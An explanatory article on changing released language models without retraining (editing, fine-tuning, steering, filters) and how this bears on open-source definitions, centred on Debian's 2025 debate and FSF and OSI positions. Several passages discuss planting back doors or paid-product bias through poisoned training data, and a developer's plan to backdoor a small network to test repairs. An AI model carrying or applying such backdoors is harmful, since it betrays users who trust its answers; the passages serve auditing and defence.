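# Editing released language models without retraining, and whether it bears on openness

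## Changing a finished language model, and what openness means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies and research institutes train these models at great expense, then release them in some form. After release, people can still change individual facts in a model, weaken its knowledge of a subject, give it new documents to read or screen its answers, all without retraining it.

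People dispute whether this makes a released model "open". The word comes from software, where openness has long included the freedom to change the program. Those who apply it to AI disagree about what someone must receive to change a model properly.

### What a finished model consists of

A model is a fairly short piece of code plus a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the code uses in its calculations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions.

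Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks, or layers. In each block, an attention step first adds information from other positions in the text to the vector at each position, so that after "the capital of France is" the vector at the last word contains information about France. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, has 61 blocks. Raschka, who compares the designs of downloadable models, notes how similar they still are to GPT-2 from 2019.

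The feed-forward step holds a large share of the weights, and researchers have come to read it as a kind of lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the step, leaving out some small constants, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row $k_i$ of $K$ is a key, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points the same way as that key. The matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is a value, and the step adds up the values, each weighted by $f(x \cdot k_i)$. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers this reading, as one interpretation among others, and gives the usual number of keys as four times the length of $x$.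 A key need not stand for anything a person could name, but this reading explains why editing algorithms so often change these matrices.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which has most of the finished model's knowledge and command of language but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, using smaller, curated datasets of sample answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

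Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows unusually well how training is divided between pretraining and post-training, because its makers published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two shorter stages of at most 100 billion tokens each. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. More generally, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes post-training data as often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining data. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end graphics processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, the total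 cost is $2.75 million.

### Where a change can act

The most lasting changes alter the model's weights. Model editing changes a few facts or behaviours and is meant to leave the rest alone. Unlearning changes a model so that it acts as if it had never learned certain content. Fine-tuning continues training on a comparatively small new dataset. Each method produces a new file of numbers, which its maker can copy and pass on.

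Another method, steering, leaves the file unchanged and alters the activations, the vectors that pass between blocks while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes picking a concept, computing a direction for it (such as the difference between the activations on "Love" and on "Hate"), and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation. Removing the vector restores the old behaviour.

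Changes to the input are more familiar. They include instructions, worked examples, and retrieval, where software looks up documents when a question is asked and adds them to the input. Other methods change the output. Software can alter the scores of candidate words before the model picks one, or a filter can block or replace the finished text.

These methods need different degrees of access. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, surveyed 27 papers and found that input methods need only the ordinary interface, while methods that touch activations or weights need access to the weights. They say output methods need the weights too, because the ones they studied use the model's internal word scores. A filter that reads only finished text does not. When Si and colleagues tested eight methods on four models, the input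 methods tended to reduce unsafe answers but could worsen truthfulness and bias, and the internal methods often improved truthfulness but made the models less useful overall.

Retraining means training a model again from scratch, or repeating a large part of its original training. Light fine-tuning is harder to classify. Si and colleagues count a method as training if it uses gradients, the calculations that determine which way to adjust each weight. By that rule, even low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is training, and so are some editing algorithms. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, it replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows. LoRA would then learn 65,536 new numbers, compared with the 16.8 million in $W$.

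Grouping fine-tuning with retraining makes sense when comparing computing time, but not when discussing openness. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model needs the weights, a new dataset and standard tools, but nothing that the developer may have withheld. In that respect, LoRA, a fine-tuning method, belongs with editing rather than retraining.

The line between editing and retraining blurs again when the changes are large. The Swiss project Apertus made version 1.5 of its models by continuing to pretrain version 1.0. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report roughly 4 trillion additional tokens for the smaller model, on top of the original 15 trillion. The additional training alone used two thirds as many tokens as Olmo 3's whole pretraining, so it is hard to call it anything but retraining, even though it started from an existing model.

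### Three forms of release

A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Xu and colleagues observe that the most capable models are hosted. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer releases or withholds. Around 2023, "open-sourcing" a model usually meant releasing it in this way. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defined the term as making the architecture and weights public for anyone to use, study, modify and build on.

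Some developers publish the training code and data along with the weights. Olmo 3 and Apertus were released this way, as was the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which also comes with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every major stage of training. Such models are uncommon, and according to Xu and colleagues, they are still less capable than open-weight models.

The last two forms differ greatly. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight entries met either the criterion for access to training code or the one for replicable data, while all 14 entries in the more open group met both. Part of this contrast results from the grouping itself, since Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the releases. Still, the open-weight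 scores show that a person who downloads a typical open-weight model gets the trained weights and very little of what went into producing them.

### An out-of-date prime minister

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). A model whose training data stop before that date will probably still name Starmer as prime minister, which raises the question of who can correct it.

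If the model is hosted, a user can state the correct name in the prompt. A business that builds on the interface can add a news search, or a filter that catches the old name. These fixes work only where someone has applied them. Only the owner can correct the fact in the weights, unless the owner offers fine-tuning as a service. Once the owner corrects it, every user gets the new answer.

With open weights, anyone who has downloaded the model can do all of this. They can also change the file without anyone's help, by fine-tuning the model on sentences about Burnham or running an editing algorithm on a few feed-forward matrices. If the licence allows it, they can publish the corrected copy. But the correction spreads slowly. Seger and colleagues point out that developers of downloadable models cannot make users install a patch, so old copies will keep naming Starmer for as long as people run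 them.

A good correction also has to update related answers without changing unrelated ones. Burnham had until recently been mayor of Greater Manchester, according to ABC7's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026), so a model that calls him prime minister but still places him in the mayor's office is only half corrected. The model also should not start naming him as prime minister of Canada. Researchers use the term locality for the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

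Someone who also has the training code and data can add newer reporting and continue pretraining, or retrain the model from scratch, though either would be absurd for changing one name. The data also make it possible to look for where an answer came from, and Ettinger and colleagues present tracing a model's reasoning back to its training text as a main benefit of releasing everything.

The example is a favorable case for editing weights, because the fault is small and the right answer is known. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), a summary of a meeting on AI openness that Mozilla co-hosted, describes a harder case in which a model has learned from fraudulent data. Marda wrote that removing the data's influence from finished weights was often challenging and still a research problem. Someone with the data and enough money could at least remove the bad documents and train the model again.

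### The preferred form for making modifications

The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. In AI, people usually shorten these to use, study, modify and share. The Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes the GNU licences, makes access to source code a precondition for changing a program and for distributing the changes.

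The standard definition of source code dates from the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989), which defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Version 3 of the licence uses the same words, as does OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), a glossary entry from a software security group. Point 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) adopts the same test. It requires a program to come with source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it, and excludes deliberately obscured code and "intermediate forms", such as the output of a translator program.

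The test is easy to apply to an ordinary program. A programmer writes readable text, and another program, the compiler, turns it into machine code. When a bug appears, anyone who has the text can edit it and compile again with little effort. Hardly anyone would rather work on the machine code, so the test has the same answer for the author and for a stranger.

The Foundation describes source code as whatever form a developer changes in order to develop the program. For a model, that form depends on what the developer is trying to do. Developers building a new generation often change the data and the training code and start over, while those improving an existing model usually start from its weights, as the Apertus team did. A strict reader could call weights an intermediate form because, like machine code, they are unreadable and produced automatically, but developers do start from them,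 as they would from source code. Marda called the idea of modifying the source code "fuzzy" because the training data, the weights or some combination might each count as the source.

The preferred form also depends on who wants to change the model. A laboratory with a thousand spare processors may well prefer the data, but a hospital with one machine will prefer the weights, because it could do nothing with several trillion tokens of text. This problem did not arise with the 1989 wording, since an author and a user of ordinary software want the same file. Having the data also does not guarantee that someone can reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the Linux kernel, which anyone can reliably rebuild from its source, with language models, whose own creators struggle to repeat a training run. The Initiative says "nobody had a clear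 answer" about the preferred form for AI when it began work on its Open Source AI Definition. The definition is a compromise that accepts a detailed description of the data where the data themselves cannot be shared.

### Four views

Some people consider a model open enough if anyone may download and change its weights. Others hold that real modification requires the training data, because without it people can adjust the finished model but cannot repeat its training. Others treat openness as a matter of degree, so that releasing the weights makes a model partly open, and releasing the code and data makes it more so. Some do not think that being easy to change makes a release any more open.

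All four positions concern the freedom to modify. None of the main definitions names the ability to edit a model after release as a separate criterion. The closest wording is in the Open Source Initiative's notes on the Open Source Definition, which explain the source-code rule with the words "we require that modification be made easy". The rule requires publishers to provide the source code, but it does not limit how much work a particular change may then take.

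## The view that modifiable weights are enough

Early in 2025, the software company Red Hat came close to the view that modifiable weights are enough. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, said that open source AI requires at least weights under an open source licence, combined with open source software. He called this a starting point and encouraged more transparency about training. The company's own magazine, Red Hat Research Quarterly (2025), said Wright had "smartly sidestepped" the problem of definition.

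### From the preferred form to the weights

The argument starts from the GPL's test, under which source code is the form a developer would prefer to modify. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, applies much the same test to the main section of its software archive, under rules called the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Debian developer Sam Hartman makes the fullest case for weights in *A Different Take on AI* (2025), a long message to one of the project's mailing lists. Hartman proposed identifying the preferred form by looking at what software authors do when they change a model. He later added that Debian already works this way, generally accepting whatever form a program's developers and packagers use to make changes.

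For large language models, that form is usually the weights. Aigars Mahinovs (2025) wrote in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* that people usually take a model that already has general knowledge and a command of language, then train it further on material from their own field or company. Wright wrote that the community now makes most improvements without access to the original training data. In the same Debian thread as Mahinovs, Stefano Zacchiroli, a professor of computer science, agreed that most changes to big models will start from the weights. His agreement is telling because he was arguing the other side and thinks it better to have the data than not. None of them offered a count.

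Hartman's *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) adds a more everyday example, the spam filter rspamd, which learns from messages that its user submits. Hartman keeps the filter current by updating its trained state with new messages week after week, and has not kept all the old ones.

Another argument for this view is that the alternative, rebuilding a model from its data, requires so much material. According to Hartman, rebuilding DeepSeekMath, a Chinese model for mathematics, would require the training data of the coding model that DeepSeek started from, a large part of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and the scripts and random seeds used to select the mathematical pages. At least one other language model helped with the selection, so its training data would be needed too. Mahinovs gave the size of a single 2025 release of Common Crawl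 as 99 tebibytes compressed and 468 uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

Someone who paid to retrain a language model would still end up with a different one because, as far as Mahinovs knew, the training tools cannot reproduce a result bit for bit. If they wanted to change one thing in the existing model, they would get a similar model with an unknown number of other changes. Mahinovs therefore distinguished modifying a language model, which does not require the original training data, from recreating it, which does. On this view, the weights are the source if the freedom at stake is the freedom to modify.

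Hartman had two further reasons for not requiring training data. The first was that only well-funded organisations could use the data, so a rule meant to help individuals would favour the largest companies. The second was that data can become unavailable. If a copyright dispute forced a developer to withdraw part of a dataset, a model that had counted as free would no longer do so, and neither would any program built on it, even though the model's weights had not changed.

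### The comparison with a compiled program

Critics reply that a file of weights resembles machine code. Pappacoda (2025), in slides for the conference talk *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*, compared source code to training data, a compiler to a neural network, and a program to a trained model. Under *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* on the news site LWN, a reader called kleptog doubted that people would do anything except use the final model. Another reader, mb (2025), replied sarcastically, "Why would you want to have the source? Just use the binary!"

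Kleptog then replied that a compiled program is good only for running, whereas weights can be used to make new models. Supporters of this view rely on that argument. It overstates the difference, since programmers sometimes patch machine code, but they do so when they have nothing better, while people who fine-tune models mostly choose to work from the weights. Christian Kastner, a Debian developer, had long held that modification meant being able to run a changed training process. He admitted to "a slight doubt" after DeepSeek built something useful from Meta's Llama without Meta's data.

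Two comparisons with ordinary software show that an unreadable file can be source. Hartman compared fine-tuning to work in Smalltalk, a programming system in which people change a running program from inside and save its whole state to a file. Mahinovs imagined a code editor that stores its settings as a memory dump, which a maintainer ships after spending years on the configuration. The dump is unreadable, but the editor can load, change and save it, and the maintainer has no better version to offer. These comparisons fit a model less well when its developer keeps a second form, the dataset.

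Gard (2025), replying to *A Different Take on AI*, asked why the same reasoning would not excuse ordinary software derived from non-free software, such as a game project that began with leaked code. Hartman had already discussed a related case in the first message, the compressed JavaScript that programs often include. People usually update it by replacing the whole file with a newer release, but Debian still requires the readable version because it wants individuals to be able to change anything they like. Hartman argues that the analysis comes out differently for AI. The reason has to be cost, since a volunteer can edit readable JavaScript and rebuild it but cannot afford to edit a base model's training data and retrain the model.

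The LWN reader taladar made a more basic complaint, that even experts struggle to change a model deliberately to fix one flawed answer, which makes weights an odd sort of source code. That is fair, but publishing the training data would not solve the problem. Hartman doubted that anyone could find what causes a bias even in one of the smaller datasets used for DeepSeekMath. He thought it would be more effective to train the bias out with a method such as ORPO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

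### Two proposals to Debian

In April 2025 Mo Zhou, another Debian developer, proposed a resolution to keep models without their training data out of Debian's main archive. Hartman and Mahinovs each wrote an alternative, and neither text simply declares that weights are source.

Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* (2025) would require software that includes a model to come with a preferred form for modifying that model. The original training data could qualify, as could a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning, especially if users could swap in a different base model. In some cases a model with tools for further training could also qualify, provided its developers work that way themselves. Every part would need a free licence, which in Hartman's view ruled out Llama 3.

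The last sentence of the proposal narrows this considerably, because it says that nothing counts as the preferred form if the software's developers keep a better one private. For an office program with a built-in assistant, the developers are the people who wrote the office program. They probably never had the base model's data, so they have no advantage over their users. For the base model itself, the developer is the laboratory that trained it. If the laboratory prefers to work from a dataset it has not published, the weights might not count as the preferred form. Hartman's rule is about software built on models, and Hartman professed not to care much whether Debian called the base models free.

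When a colleague pressed the spam-filter example, Hartman concluded that under this rule the trained filter could count as free if Hartman had deleted the old messages. If Hartman had kept them, Debian's archive team would have to decide whether having them gave Hartman an advantage over everyone else. The rule could therefore give two identical files different verdicts, with the better one going to the developer who destroyed the data. This happens because the rule judges openness by whether the author and the public can work from the same material, and it would trouble anyone who thinks the data valuable in themselves.

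Mahinovs's *Draft* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which weights alone would not be enough. It identifies the real source as "Training Data Information", a term based on the Open Source AI Definition, and treats the data itself as an intermediate product, like a file that a compiler creates while building a program. Developers would have to describe their data collection and processing completely enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If retraining were too expensive or impractical, they would also have to provide ways to modify the trained model directly.

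In April Mahinovs said that the trained model is the preferred form for adapting a language model. But by mid-May Mahinovs was arguing that the actual source code is the pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the data, because a developer would sooner adjust a script than edit gigabytes of text by hand. Hartman seconded the draft but worried, in an exchange that Mahinovs quoted, that a description of the data "does not guarantee that I can modify a model" in practice.

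Debian never voted on either text. Zacchiroli seconded Hartman's so that voters would have an alternative, without yet knowing how to rank it. Zhou withdrew the main proposal because the project was not ready to decide. Hartman then withdrew the alternative on 8 May, when it still lacked the required seconds (Hartman, *Withdrawing my option*, 2025). The official record, Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), lists only Zhou's text, with eight seconders. A separate Debian resolution in August 2026 concerned the use of language models in the project.

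### People who run models at home

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about using and adapting models on one's own hardware. Its members mostly want to run models, whereas Debian's developers were deciding what to distribute. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts into 56 topics. They sampled much-discussed threads from 23 relevant topics and a pool of unclassified posts, and one researcher read the threads and coded them by theme. They report the sample size as 134 posts in one passage and 124 in another.

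Lee and colleagues found two camps, purists and pragmatists, and the purists disagreed among themselves. Some purists would call a model open source only if others could rebuild it, which takes the code, the data and the weights. Others reasoned from traditional software licences, which they read as never requiring a program's icons and similar assets to be open, so long as users could substitute their own. They put weights in the same class as icons, so they considered it enough to publish the code that runs the model, which is even less than Red Hat asks.

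The pragmatists cared about what a release let them do. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" and considered the weights far more valuable. Another thought Meta's releases were in the spirit of open source, since hardly anyone could retrain such a model in a bedroom. These members' views support Hartman's premise about how people work, but not quite the conclusion, because they valued weights above source, which doesn't require believing that weights *are* source.

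Lee and colleagues concluded that the community thinks of openness pragmatically, but they coded 58 passages under terminological rigour and 32 under pragmatism about openness. These counts don't measure how many people hold each view, since the passages come from popular threads and one person can account for several. The forum also attracts people who already find downloaded weights useful, so it is a good place to learn why they do, but not how many others agree.

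### When developers go back to the data

The argument is weakest when developers build a new version of a model. Russ Allbery told the Debian list that anyone who wanted to retrain a model would normally start from the existing dataset, then add to it or filter it. Allbery, who had packaged the backgammon program gnubg for years and treated its neural network weights as source by default, was no longer sure this was right. Another participant had recently had to retrain an object-recognition model from scratch because fine-tuning was not enough. Zacchiroli concluded that most changes may start from the weights, but that the most general way of changing a model requires the full dataset and pipeline.

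One answer is Mahinovs's distinction between modifying a model and recreating it. On this view, a model retrained on different data is a new model, so being unable to make it doesn't limit the freedom to modify the old one. But nobody draws this line for ordinary software, where a programmer who rewrites half the source code and recompiles it has modified the program.

Mahinovs also argued that a form cannot be the preferred one if almost nobody can use it, and imagined a model that needed 100,000 top-end processors for a month and a few billion dollars. Soren Stoutner disagreed and thought the hardware was irrelevant to whether a dataset is free. Mahinovs has a point about a model of that size, but the figures were hypothetical, and many companies and some universities could afford Olmo 3's $2.75 million. The argument from cost also doesn't hold for small models. Hartman accepted this, calling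 the original data "a great option" wherever full retraining is practical.

Hartman's better answer is that most projects never improve a base model. They keep their own fine-tuning data, try it on several base models, and move to a new one when it performs better. They download the next version instead of building it, so they only need to be able to edit what they made themselves.

This works as long as somebody keeps releasing good base models on free terms. One reply to Hartman said that if a developer publishes version 1 under a free licence and version 2 under a proprietary one, the projects built around version 1 become outdated along with it, because only the original developer can improve the base. By contrast, users of an ordinary free program can take the source of version 1 and write their own version 2.

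## The view that real modification needs the training data

Mo Zhou, who started the Debian debate, thinks this dependence on the original developer is a good reason to require the data. He argued this in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, a message he sent to other Debian developers shortly before the Open Source Initiative released its definition. If model developers could hide their datasets, he wrote, outsiders could build on a model but not inspect how it was made or improve the model itself.

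Zhou's example is a model that starts to say toxic things or deliver advertisements. Without the original training data, he says, only the maker can diagnose the fault, remove the advertisements and produce an improved model. In an ordinary open source program the fix is trivial, since anyone can delete the code for a pop-up advertisement and recompile. Zhou calls a model with a free licence and hidden data "ToxicCandy", a name from a policy he had drafted for Debian six years earlier.

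Someone who has only the compiled program can sometimes remove a pop-up by finding and overwriting the instruction that opens it. But they don't learn why it was there or what else the program does, and they will need a new patch for the next release. On this view, editing finished weights is the same kind of repair. The usual reply is that weights, unlike machine code, are a good starting point for new work. That isn't quite enough, because many proprietary programs also support new work through plug-ins and aren't considered open source for that reason.

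Zhou makes a strong claim by saying "nobody", and a single fine-tuning run that removed the advertisements would refute half of it. Others in the debate wanted the training data for reasons that would still hold after such a result.

### Changes that cannot start from the weights

Zacchiroli made the technical argument most carefully. He granted that most changes to big models start from the weights, and that most organisations, Debian included, lack the resources to retrain such a model. But he argued that "there are simply things that you cannot do starting from the trained model". He thought it was a mistake to treat a model released with its training data as equal to one released without it, and he wanted Debian to debate how much to require.

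Zacchiroli gave no example, but the LWN reader danielthompson did in *Back to basics*, in the discussion that followed pabs (2025). To rid a model of misogyny, danielthompson would filter the misogynistic text out of the training set rather than try to train the attitude out of the finished weights. If a model merely under-represents some group, though, further training might fill the gap.

If that is right, the argument applies much better to removing things from a model than to adding them, yet some of its supporters' examples involve adding. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 5*, a podcast interview, Zhou said that fixing a face recognition network trained on few Asian faces takes the original dataset, so that new images can be combined with the old ones. New photographs and the existing weights might be enough. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria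 Cut Through It*, argues that fine-tuning a Chinese model to stop refusing questions cannot restore history that was never in its training data. But having the original data would not help either, because someone would still have to supply new text containing that history.

Another reader in the LWN thread, farnz, thought that even removal might one day be possible without the training data. As evidence, farnz cited Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had altered the model's activations, not its weights, but farnz's general point still holds. Zacchiroli's argument depends on what current editing techniques can do, and could weaken as they improve.

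### Source as something to read

Russ Allbery, replying to Mahinovs, wanted source code to pass the GPL's test and also be auditable, so that people or their tools could see how someone built the software. Weights allow some changes, Allbery wrote, but they don't show what choices the developers made, for instance in labelling the data. Allbery called this definition of source code personal and "expansive", and it does go beyond the GPL's wording. But it has some basis in the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms, which include studying a program as well as changing it.

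Much of Allbery's concern was about tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door, which makes the model answer certain prompts as the attacker chose. A company that gives away weights also has a financial motive to make the model speak well of its own products, or those of companies that have paid it. Such bias is subtler than Zhou's advertisements and harder to edit away, because a user has to notice a fault before correcting it.

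Allbery expected people who had the training data to build tools that look for the planted material. Without the data, they would have to reverse-engineer the model, which is far harder. Allbery was more cautious than Zhou about removing the material, hoping that people could isolate the relevant data and, at least for smaller models, rebuild without it.

Pappacoda quotes a medical example in which a model identified an unknown biomarker associated with cancer, and researchers could verify the finding only because they had the dataset. Jasser, who is concerned with schools, argues that when a model leaves events out of a history lesson, a teacher cannot tell whether the training data lacked them, someone removed them during curation, or the developer suppressed them afterwards. Jasser had asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for an educational app about major protests in history, and the result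 included none from China. This was a single test, run through Kimi's own app before the weights were released, and Jasser acknowledges that Kimi's app might have had its own filter. With the weights, others could rule out such a filter, but they still could not see what the developer had left out of the training data.

A dishonest developer can defeat a data audit by leaving the planted documents out of the published dataset. Ordinary software can be protected against this trick with reproducible builds, in which an outsider compiles the published source and checks that the result matches the distributed program exactly. Pappacoda counts such builds as one part of delivering code securely. Developers can rarely offer this check for a large language model, since they struggle to repeat their own training runs. Published data should therefore help more with faults the developer overlooked,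 such as a poisoned web page, than with faults the developer put there.

### The same footing as the maker

For pabs, free software is about giving the author and distant recipients roughly equal access to a work, in law and in practice. The equality is never complete, because part of any work stays in its author's head and few people own the computers to train a large model. But pabs argued that without the training data, even a recipient with the computers is not on equal terms with the author. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, adds that for many models most of the work seems to go into collecting and curating the dataset. Outsiders who cannot see the dataset have no natural way to contribute to that work.

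The argument is persuasive when a company withholds its training data, but it is harder to apply when the developer has nothing better than the weights to modify. Debian has shipped gnubg, a backgammon program, since 2001, and for twenty years nobody asked where its weights came from. Allbery suspected that some developers discard their training data because they would start over if they ever had to retrain. In reply, Vernon (2025) wondered what the preferred form for modification would then be.

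On LWN, a reader called Wol answered that people who share everything they have are giving a gift, and that nobody should demand extra work from them. Farnz replied that Debian would not be demanding anything, only deciding what to call free. Pabs thought the answer depended on why the author had thrown the source away. Allbery would insist on the data even if the developer never kept it, arguing that source should mean more than having the same materials as the original author.

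The two arguments therefore lead to different conclusions about Hartman's spam filter. If Hartman had deleted the old messages, the author and the recipients would be in the same position, but there would still be nothing to audit. So people who agree about a large company's new language model can easily disagree about a small program whose author kept no records.

### Debian's withdrawn resolution

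Zhou's resolution of April 2025, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, covered any AI model that had a free licence but lacked either publicly accessible training data or the original training program. It would have kept such models out of the main section of the archive but left open whether the "non-free" section could take them. Its eight seconders included Kastner and Pappacoda.

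In an appendix that Debian hosts, Zhou acknowledged that his position would keep almost every useful existing model out of the main section. Free software communities could not easily train large models themselves, he wrote, so they might end up defining free AI without being able to make any. But users could still download models from elsewhere, and Debian's mirrors would not have to carry packages of 10 gigabytes or more.

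The proposal's wording left open whether Debian itself had to host the training data. The developer Ian Jackson took it to mean that the training data and code must be in Debian's main section, as an LWN reader called geofft noted. Zacchiroli, commenting on an earlier draft, had asked whether Debian might just refer to data hosted elsewhere. Thorsten Glaser's stricter rival proposal, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), would bar a model even from the non-free section unless its developers had trained it only on legally obtained works and honoured all those works' licences.

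In May Zhou withdrew Proposal A, on condition that it would return if rival proposals suddenly found enough sponsors. He explained in *withdrawing Proposal A* (Zhou, 2025) that people with other opinions had had too little time to write alternatives, which would have made any result less convincing. Voters also could not tell how the rule would affect existing packages. Zhou planned to scan the whole archive for files that might contain a model. A person would check files such as those in certain text formats that held more than a thousand numbers.

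He also planned to plant a back door in a small neural network, using a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) and only software and data already in Debian's main section. He would then see how those who consider weights the preferred form repaired the network by changing its weights. When Hartman withdrew the alternative, he apologised to Zhou that the project had not been ready after his months of work.

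Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal in February 2026 in *Re* (2026), a message to a Debian list. That August, Debian held a separate vote on using language models in the project's own work. The winning text, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits such tools and leaves the existing rules on software freedom in force. Debian's members have still not voted on whether a model needs its training data to count as free.

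### The Free Software Foundation and others

The Free Software Foundation has gone further than Debian in stating a position, but it has not finished writing a rule. In October 2024 it announced a working group on machine learning and a preliminary statement, according to its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024). The news site FOSS Force quotes the main requirement, that an application is free only if "all its training data and the related scripts" respect users' four freedoms.

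Two of the Foundation's staff, Kooyman and Siewicz, explained the thinking at the FOSDEM conference in February 2025. In their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, they say that users should receive all they need to control the computing they do with machine learning. That means being able to retrain from scratch as well as train incrementally, so weights that people can fine-tune are not enough. They also say that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code. The Foundation can therefore ask what users need for control without deciding whether weights or data are the preferred form.

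Kooyman and Siewicz called the criteria a work in progress without deadlines, and the criteria still appear to be unfinished. The opening items in the December issue of the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) do not mention them. The Foundation has not softened its demand for training data. In spring 2026 it urged Anthropic, which had apparently trained on a book whose copyright the Foundation holds, to share its complete training inputs with every user, as Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports.

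The Software Freedom Conservancy, another American nonprofit, set out an ideal rather than a minimum in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), asking developers to identify all training data and publish it under a free licence. The statement covers only programming assistants and disclaims being a definition. It could hardly be one, since it would reserve the ideal system for writing free software, while the Foundation's four freedoms allow any purpose. By June 2026 the Conservancy had turned to a more immediate problem, and its *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026) gives practical advice to people who use such systems when contributing to free software, including how to limit the damage from proprietary ones.

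Jasser counts a model as open source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public, under licences that allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute them. He names the Allen Institute's OLMo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and LLM360's K2 among the few that meet these conditions. Even these models may not strictly meet the condition on data, because a free licence on a collection of web pages does not cover the pages themselves.

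### The cost of keeping the data and using it

Critics of a data requirement point to the expense, and its supporters mostly concede the facts for large language models. The largest package in Debian is 1 gigabyte, according to Pappacoda, while the original dataset for GPT-2, a 2019 model, was 40 gigabytes. Zhou said in the podcast that training at a reasonable speed needs graphics processors, which depended on proprietary drivers. Because Debian runs its infrastructure on free software, it could not have retrained a network there even with all the data.

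Pappacoda answered that many AI models are not language models, and that the limits change over time. TinyStories, a dataset for very small language models, takes up only about 2 gigabytes. Allbery accepted that storage was a serious practical problem but did not think it excused Debian from providing source.

The expense of retraining is a strong objection to demanding data so that people can retrain models, because hardly anyone will. It is a weaker objection to demanding data so that people can search it for planted advertising. That takes storage and patience but no training run, and one group can publish the result for everybody. Danielthompson admitted that, for now, having the training set would make no practical difference to what an ordinary programmer can do with a large model. But computers improve, and danielthompson feared that nobody will make open training sets unless people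 ask for them.

### Data that nobody may share

A developer may be willing to publish a dataset but have no right to, for example because it contains medical records or other people's photographs. Allbery answers that a model can be lawful and ethical without being free. He thinks training a program to recognise cats is probably fair use of other people's cat photographs. But if the photographers have not agreed to free redistribution, the program has no source that Debian can pass on, and Allbery would class it as proprietary.

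The Free Software Foundation reasons in much the same way about medical data. In the passage that FOSS Force (2025) quotes, the Foundation says it would call an application nonfree if the patient records were withheld, but that using it could be "ethically excusable" for a vital job such as diagnosing disease. The software components would have to be free, and users would have to be able to train the model further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both. In the Foundation's view, incremental training can therefore help excuse a model but cannot make it free.

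Even training data that anyone may share would add work for Debian's reviewers. Zacchiroli pointed out that some training data, very probably including gnubg's, is not subject to copyright and so has no licence. The reviewers normally approve a licence once and apply that decision to every program that uses it, but they would have to judge unlicensed data case by case.

Separating "free" from "acceptable" keeps the definition consistent, but it gives the same label to a hospital that is not allowed to publish its patients' records and a company that prefers to keep its dataset secret.

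## The Open Source Initiative's compromise and the graded scales

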